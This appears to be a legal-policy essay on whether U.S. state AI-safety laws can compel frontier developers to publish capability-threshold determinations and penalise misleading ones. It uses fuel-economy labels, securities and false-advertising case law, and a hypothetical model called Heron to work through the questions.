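Every new car sold in the United States must carry a label giving its fuel economy in miles per gallon. No car has one true figure, because fuel use depends on speed, weather and the driver. Federal regulations therefore specify the test method. Technicians run the car on rollers in a laboratory, following set schedules of speeds and stops. Since the 2008 model year, the calculation has also accounted for faster driving, air conditioning and cold weather. Carmakers do most of the testing, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats some of it. The label warns buyers that their results will vary.

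The regulations also fix the arithmetic. The combined figure gives city driving a weight of 55% and highway driving 45%, and it averages gallons per mile, not miles per gallon. For a car that gets 25 miles per gallon in the city and 35 on the highway, the calculation is

1 / (0.55/25 + 0.45/35) ≈ 28.7,

which rounds to 29. If the EPA swapped the two weights, the same car would get 29.7, which rounds to 30. The weights are a convention, yet few people would call the 29 an opinion, since anyone who followed the rules would get nearly the same number. Nutrition labels work similarly. Food makers may calculate calories by counting four for each gram of protein or carbohydrate and nine for each gram of fat, although the energy a person gets from real food varies.

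"Heron answered 45 of 100 questions correctly, with one attempt at each and no internet access" is a fact in the same sense. SB 53 doesn't name a method, so each developer chooses its own. That makes scores hard to compare across companies, but each score is still a fact as long as the developer states its settings.

The comparison with fuel-economy labels helps less with the threshold decision. A buyer can't tell from a rating of 29 miles per gallon whether the car is economical enough. The closest the label comes to that judgment is a score from 1 to 10 for fuel economy and greenhouse gases, which the EPA assigns from a published table. A capability threshold could work the same way, with a fixed score for each level. But current thresholds depend on words such as "significantly", and no table defines which test results count as significant.

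Even a mechanical rating could mislead readers, because they can't check a biology threshold against their own experience the way drivers can roughly check a fuel-economy rating against their fuel receipts.

### What other people might do

Uplift concerns what strangers could do with a model, so a developer could compare it with Scope 3 emissions, which come from a company's suppliers and customers.

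Many product facts also depend on the user, however. A phone exceeds the federal exposure guidelines only if someone carries it too close to the body, and cigarettes cause harm only when someone smokes them. Scope 3 reporting failed partly because other companies held the data and the available estimates were poor. In an uplift trial, by contrast, the developer or its contractor recruits the volunteers, sets the task and keeps the records. "Six of 50 novices finished the task with Heron, and four of 50 without it" is a result from the developer's study of its own product.

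The objection is much stronger against the next step, inferring from the trial result what would-be attackers would do. A developer has no records of how attackers behave, so it has to use paid volunteers as a substitute, much as companies estimated their suppliers' emissions from industry averages. A court could therefore let a state require developers to disclose the trial result but not the inference about attackers.

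### A forecast or a present ability?

Morrison Foerster reports that the Sanchez majority contrasted predictions about climate risk with factual reports of past emissions. A determination that Heron won't help anyone build a weapon looks like a prediction too.

The state's best reply is that a capability exists now. A flammable fabric is one that would burn if a flame touched it, but people regard flammability as a present fact about the fabric. Similarly, "Heron can guide a novice through making a pathogen" is true or false today, even if no novice ever tries. Most developers word their thresholds in terms of what a model can do, so a threshold determination is closer to an ordinary product fact than a report on future climate laws is.

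That reply should persuade a judge that a determination is more than guesswork about the future. But "significantly help" still involves a value judgement, and AI developers have only proxy tests, whereas fabric makers have an agreed burn test. The reply also doesn't cover the statutory definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a danger to be "foreseeable and material". A statement about whether a danger is foreseeable and material is a forecast, and it would be the easiest part of a system card to compare with the climate reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected.

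#### Good news and bad news

Sokhansanj and Arnold see an informal pattern in the recent cases, in which judges seem warier of disclosures that undercut the company's own message or suggest its product is harmful than of disclosures that explain how the product works. One clause of SB 53 can lead to either kind. "Heron has not reached our threshold" is almost an advertisement, while "we cannot rule out that Heron would help someone make a pathogen" could drive customers away.

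A developer with favorable results has little reason to sue. The first challenge will more likely come from a company with unfavorable results, or from one that objects on principle, and judges may then assess the law based on an unflattering example. There is also principled opposition outside the companies. *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, published by the free-speech group FIRE, calls compelled speech "generally anathema to the First Amendment" whether it is fact or opinion, though it was discussing labels on AI-generated content. Courts have never gone that far for commercial disclosures, and doing so would put mandatory nutrition labels in doubt.

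### If the answer is no

A requirement to report a determination that isn't "purely factual" could still survive if the court treated the report as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. The state would first have to show a substantial interest, which should be easy. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 defence of SB 1047, calls avoiding AI catastrophes "undoubtedly a substantial government interest". *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) says courts would probably accept preventing AI risks as an important interest, but might not call it compelling because some of the risks are speculative. It argues that the case is strongest for biological weapons, by analogy with the Supreme Court decision that upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even training and advice. Both works discuss controls on models, not compelled reports.

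The state would find it harder to show that publication directly advances the interest. In Sanchez, California had studies linking reporting rules to lower emissions. Nobody appears to have measured whether publishing system cards makes an attack less likely, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The state would do better to rely on an interest in informing customers and investors, since publishing a finding directly informs them if they can understand it.

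A reporting requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny because the state could instead test models itself, encourage voluntary reports or regulate dangerous models directly. The Sanchez majority counted the availability of similar alternatives against California.

The outcome could also vary by state. A case against the RAISE Act would normally go to the Second Circuit, which upheld Vermont's mercury labels under the lenient test. A case against SB 315 would go to the Seventh Circuit. In 2006 that court struck down an Illinois law that made shops put an "18" sticker on "sexually explicit" video games. The statute defined the phrase, but the judges thought applying the definition still required a subjective opinion. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit reached a similar result for a Texas law that made booksellers rate the sexual content of books they sold to schools. A state would want to stress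 that an AI developer applies a threshold it wrote itself, while the sellers in both cases had to apply the government's standard to their own goods.

### How drafting could change the answer

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about a product and leave out interpretation. A law could do this by requiring only test procedures and scores, including the number of attempts, the tools, the token limits and the marking rules. This version would be the safest in court. In one respect it would also tell the public more than SB 53 does, because SB 53 lets a developer leave most of those details out of its "summary". But readers would get no conclusion. Few know whether a score of 45 on a virology test is alarming, and the developer's experts, who know the most about it, would not have to explain. A developer could also comply fully while choosing easy tests.

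A legislature could prevent that by specifying the test method, as the fuel-economy rules do. Every developer would run the same test under the same conditions, so readers could compare the results. But tests become outdated quickly. Within months, a virology benchmark written into law in 2025 could no longer have ruled out dangerous capabilities, and a fixed test gives developers a reason to train for it. Standard settings may also miss what a determined attacker could get from the model. An agency could update the method faster than a legislature, if it had the staff. Specifying a method also raises the earlier objection about the state's framing, though a judge would probably object less to a list of test questions than to a definition of danger.

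The law could require developers to report decisions instead of opinions. A developer would report which of its own thresholds it treated a model as having reached, on what date, and which safeguards it applied as a result. This approach follows the most defensible version of the "we concluded" argument. But readers would learn less about the model, because a cautious company and a company with an alarming test result might file identical reports.

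Allowing caveats is the easiest protection against a First Amendment challenge. LASST's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a summary of the brief that Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed in support of California, points out that xAI remains free to add context to its training-data summary. SB 53 gives developers similar freedom, so a company that rejects the idea of catastrophic AI risk can say so in its report. Caveats didn't save California's glyphosate warning, but the state wrote that warning and the sellers disagreed with it. A developer that writes both the finding and the caveats has less to object to, though there is a risk that the caveats will obscure the finding.

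Finally, a law could require companies to report judgements to an agency instead of publishing them. SB 53 already does this for risks from internal use, as the California Legislature's analysis of the bill notes. Sokhansanj adds that reporting to regulators reduces the risk of exposing trade secrets. Private reporting doesn't remove the First Amendment problem. The law in *NetChoice* failed even though only the attorney general could demand the assessments. But a company that reports privately does not have to deliver a message to its own customers, and the state could more easily argue that it had chosen the less burdensome option.

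Confidential reporting would keep most of the useful information from the public. Outside virologists couldn't criticise a determination they never saw. The Knight Institute's brief in the xAI case argues that AI companies act as gatekeepers of information about how their systems work. Confidential reports would extend access to only a few officials.

An agency could make up for some of this by publishing its own view. William Jay, another lawyer on the a16z panel, thinks companies have the weakest case against warnings that plainly come from the government. The Ninth Circuit said California had less burdensome ways to spread its message about glyphosate than making sellers do it. If the state wrote "in our view, Heron could help a novice" on its own website, it would not compel anyone to speak. But it would need experts who could defend that sentence and access to enough of the developer's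 evidence to write it.

A legislature that mainly wanted its law to survive a lawsuit could combine these options. It could require developers to publish their procedures, scores and dated decisions, and to send their forecasts and risk judgements to an agency. The public would learn that Heron scored 45 and kept its ordinary safeguards, but only officials would see why the developer thought those safeguards were enough.

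## Can a threshold statement be false in the eyes of the law?

If a court struck down the duty to publish threshold determinations because they involve too much judgement, the rest of SB 53 would probably survive, because the law has a severability clause. The surviving parts would include its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. Heron's developer might still announce that its model "does not provide meaningful uplift", as companies did before any law required such statements. To fine the company for that statement, California would have to show it was false or misleading, even though the state had already failed to persuade a court that such determinations are factual.

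The two positions conflict less than they seem to. In a compelled-speech case, a company objects to speaking at all. Under the ban, the company has already spoken in its own words, and the court asks whether those words misled people. Courts accept that people can mislead with an opinion.

### The ban in three states

SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk their models pose or about how they manage that risk. It also prohibits a large developer from making such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework". The law exempts a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances".

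The ban covers system cards and could also reach an interview or a blog post. It applies to statements that exaggerate danger as well as those that falsely reassure. The statute doesn't define "materially", but courts usually ask whether a statement would matter to a reasonable reader.

Only California's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The ban covers every frontier developer, but only large ones can be fined under SB 53. Late amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

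New York and Illinois have nearly the same ban and the same exception, as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's text show. Both states cap penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and neither lets private citizens sue under the law.

New York first chose a different rule. The RAISE Act signed in December 2025 barred developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the Act, according to the National Law Review. Its replacement was signed on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new ban covers statements made anywhere, and the attorney general doesn't have to prove that the company knew a statement was false. In exchange, companies got the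 good-faith exception and penalties much lower than the old maximums, which Morrison Foerster lists as $10 million and $30 million.

### When an opinion misleads

Securities law has the best-developed rules on misleading opinions. A company that offers shares to the public must file a registration statement, and investors can sue if the document contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. Omnicare, a pharmacy company serving nursing homes, wrote in its registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused Omnicare of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued the company.

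An appeals court ruled that Omnicare could be liable if its opinion proved false, even if it had believed it. The Supreme Court vacated that ruling, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *In Omnicare, Supreme Court Draws Distinction Between Factual Misstatements and Factual Omissions* explains. A sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact when it turns out to be wrong.

But a speaker can still be liable for an opinion it doesn't hold, or for a false fact contained in the opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) added that an opinion can mislead by omission, because readers may take it to imply something about the inquiry behind it. Morgan Lewis' *Omnicare Decision Clarifies Grounds for Section 11 Liability* gives the Court's example of a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. Investors know that legal opinions can be wrong, but they expect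 one to rest on "some meaningful legal inquiry" (quoted in Proskauer's *Supreme Court Clarifies Liability for Statements of Opinion in Registration Statements*) and to fit the information the company had at the time.

But the Court did not require a company to disclose every fact against its opinion, because readers know that opinions often involve weighing competing facts. If one of seven virologists who reviewed Heron disagreed with the other six, leaving that out would not by itself make the developer's conclusion misleading. Whether an opinion is misleading also depends on its hedges and disclaimers and on the customs of the industry, as LexBlog summarises the decision, and an investor who sues has to identify particular facts that the company left out.

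Omnicare interpreted a securities statute, so it doesn't control the meaning of SB 53, but a judge deciding whether an opinion about AI risk is "misleading" would probably still look to it. But the audiences differ. Investors in Omnicare were reading a formal filing, whereas many people who read that a model gives "no meaningful uplift" have never heard of elicitation and won't guess how little testing might support the claim.

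### A journal article and a sales brochure

Two appeals courts have considered whether a disputed scientific conclusion can count as false advertising under the federal Lanham Act, and they reached different results on different facts.

The Second Circuit's *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.* (2013) concerned rival treatments for premature babies with weak lungs. Chiesi, which made one of them, paid for a study of hospital data. The resulting peer-reviewed article reported that babies given ONY's product were 49.6% more likely to die than babies given Chiesi's. ONY sued, alleging that the article had left out data on how long babies stayed in hospital, which would have shown that Chiesi's patients were healthier to begin with.

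The court threw out the claim. It accepted that a conclusion like this is verifiable in principle, but held that where scientists genuinely disagree, such conclusions are "more closely akin to matters of opinion". Other scientists can repeat the work or challenge the reasoning, and judges are poorly placed to settle the dispute. The protection applies only if the data are not fraudulent and the article describes the data and methods accurately. ONY had not alleged that anyone faked data, and the article disclosed both Chiesi's funding and the possibility that different doses explained the result. A press release that accurately repeated the conclusions was also lawful.

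The Fifth Circuit's *Eastman Chemical Company v. PlastiPure, Incorporated* (2014) concerned a claim in a sales brochure. PlastiPure, which sold a plastic resin, included a chart reporting that products made from a rival's plastic, Tritan, had significant estrogenic activity, meaning that they released chemicals that mimic estrogen. A sister company had tested more than 500 plastic products for a journal article, but the article never mentioned Tritan by name. Four laboratories had tested Tritan and found no such activity, and a jury found PlastiPure's claims false.

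The Fifth Circuit rejected PlastiPure's argument, based on *ONY*, that a claim about a live scientific controversy is an opinion. The court treats a "specific and measurable claim" as a statement of fact if evidence can show it to be true or false, and an advertisement isn't protected just because scientists still disagree. The brochure went to customers without the data, methods and conflicts of interest that a full study would disclose. The companies could still publish their research, but they could not use those claims to sell plastic. They could ask the trial court to lift the ban if new research proved them right.

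A system card has features of both documents. It describes tests, sometimes at length, but it is not peer reviewed, and a company publishes it when it launches a product. In a post on her legal blog the day after the *ONY* decision, Tushnet (2013) noted that some of the decision's language might limit it to claims made to specialised audiences. On that reading, "no meaningful uplift" would be most likely to be protected in a technical chapter that lets a virologist judge the inference. The same sentence in a launch announcement, with no methods attached, would look much more like the brochure.

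*ONY* matters most in New York because the Second Circuit covers that state and applied the same reasoning to New York's General Business Law, which now contains the RAISE Act. Neither decision binds courts in California or Illinois.

*Eastman* also depends on the speech being commercial, because states may freely stop false or misleading commercial speech. If a court decided that system cards were not commercial speech, as the *Sanchez* majority decided about climate-risk reports, a state would need a stronger justification for fining a company over its system card.

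### Three cases about Heron

#### A score the developer did not get

Suppose Heron's system card reports 45 correct answers, but the test log shows 55. The claim is specific, the log shows it is false, and *ONY* doesn't protect invented data. The error is clearly material because it moves Heron from above the pass mark of 50 to below it. Reporting 45 when the log shows 44 probably wouldn't be a material error.

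The developer could make the weak reply that a score on virology questions is not a statement "about catastrophic risk". The company published the score as the result of a catastrophic-risk assessment, and a false score also misstates how it carried out its framework. Still, to fine the company, the state has to stress what the measurement was for, although it would stress that the score of 45 is only a measurement when defending the duty to publish.

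The good-faith exception does not apply if someone changed the number deliberately. It would probably apply if the marking software wrongly rejected ten correct answers and the company had checked a sample by hand without noticing the error. The company would find the exception much harder to claim if an employee had pointed out the fault before publication. Such a warning could well become known, because SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents when they report violations to the attorney general.

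#### "No meaningful uplift" after a weak test

In this case the score of 45 is genuine, but the testers asked each question once, gave Heron no tools and left its safety filters on. Heron refused to answer 30 of the 100 questions, and the testers marked the refusals as wrong. The system card mentions none of this. It says that Heron "does not provide meaningful uplift", and the safety officer sincerely believes it.

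The attorney general would struggle to prove such a vague sentence false, but could more easily argue that it is misleading. Under Omnicare's reasoning, a reader would expect a company that says this to have made a serious attempt to find out. The attorney general could also point to an omitted fact, the 30 refusals, which bears on whether the test measured Heron's ability at all.

The developer has two decent replies. It could cite industry custom and say that informed readers don't expect a full description of the elicitation, since a review of three leading system cards from 2025 found that none gave one. It could also cite a securities case, quoted by the Second Circuit in *ONY*, in which a trial judge said companies need not report only "information from optimal studies". The second reply answers the complaint that the test could have been better, but not the complaint that the company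 didn't disclose how poor it was.

The attorney general probably has the better case on the refusals. The developer would probably win if the only weakness were that the testers allowed one attempt instead of ten. Its defense would be much weaker if it also held an unpublished result in which Heron scored 70 with the filters off, because its conclusion would then conflict with information it already had.

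If the company's framework promised to test without filters, it may be simpler for the attorney general to seek a penalty for failing to follow the framework. No judge would then have to decide what "meaningful" means, and the good-faith exception wouldn't apply, because in all three states it covers only false or misleading statements. The attorney general couldn't seek this penalty if the company had promised nothing specific.

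#### An honest call that proves wrong

Now suppose the developer switched off the filters, fine-tuned Heron on worked examples and spent 200 hours trying to raise its score. In March it concluded that Heron had not reached the threshold. It published all of this and reported that two of seven outside virologists disagreed with the conclusion. In November a researcher using a new scaffold showed that novices could make a harmless virus with Heron that they could not make without it, and everyone now accepts that the developer's determination was wrong.

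If a court treats the determination as an opinion, the developer is not liable, because it believed what it wrote and disclosed the basis. If a court follows *Eastman* and treats the determination as a factual claim about what Heron could do, the claim was false, but the developer can still rely on the statutory exception, because the circumstances that matter are those in March, when nobody had the new scaffold. The developer should therefore win either way, so the line between fact and opinion matters less here than in advertising law.

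It would lose that protection if it repeated the sentence in December, knowing about the new result. Whether leaving the old system card online would have the same effect is less clear, because the ban is on making a false statement, and none of the three laws expressly requires a developer to correct an old card.

### Would companies say less?

A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, since silence is safer than an interview that a prosecutor might later call misleading. The commenter thinks the effect would be worse for views that contradict prevailing opinion, and compares it to the debates over COVID-19.

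The duty to publish limits how much a large company can hold back. It must still summarise its assessments and their results, and in all three states the maximum penalty for failing to publish is the same as for a false statement. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million, though the laws don't say whether repeating one sentence in ten places counts as ten violations. Fines this small seem unlikely to silence a company that wants to speak, and they may not deter misleading statements either.

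The objection is stronger for speech that no law requires, such as a researcher's warning about the next model or an executive's guess in an interview. The good-faith exception should protect most of these statements in the end. But the laws don't say who has to prove good faith, and a company's lawyers may prefer that employees say nothing rather than have a court decide the question.

A company can also publish everything the law requires and still say very little. For example, "We cannot rule out uplift" is nearly impossible to prove false. A developer might skip hard tests to avoid an awkward score. New York's original rule would have encouraged this, because a developer that skips a test doesn't know the result. The current wording is better, because a developer that skipped the obvious tests would struggle to defend its conclusion as reasonable.

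Under *Omnicare* and *ONY*, however, a conclusion is safer when the company accurately describes the basis for it. A cautious lawyer could advise Heron's developer to publish the 30 refusals next to its conclusion, or to delete the conclusion. Deleting it would be risky only if a court read the duty to summarise "results" to cover threshold determinations as well as scores.
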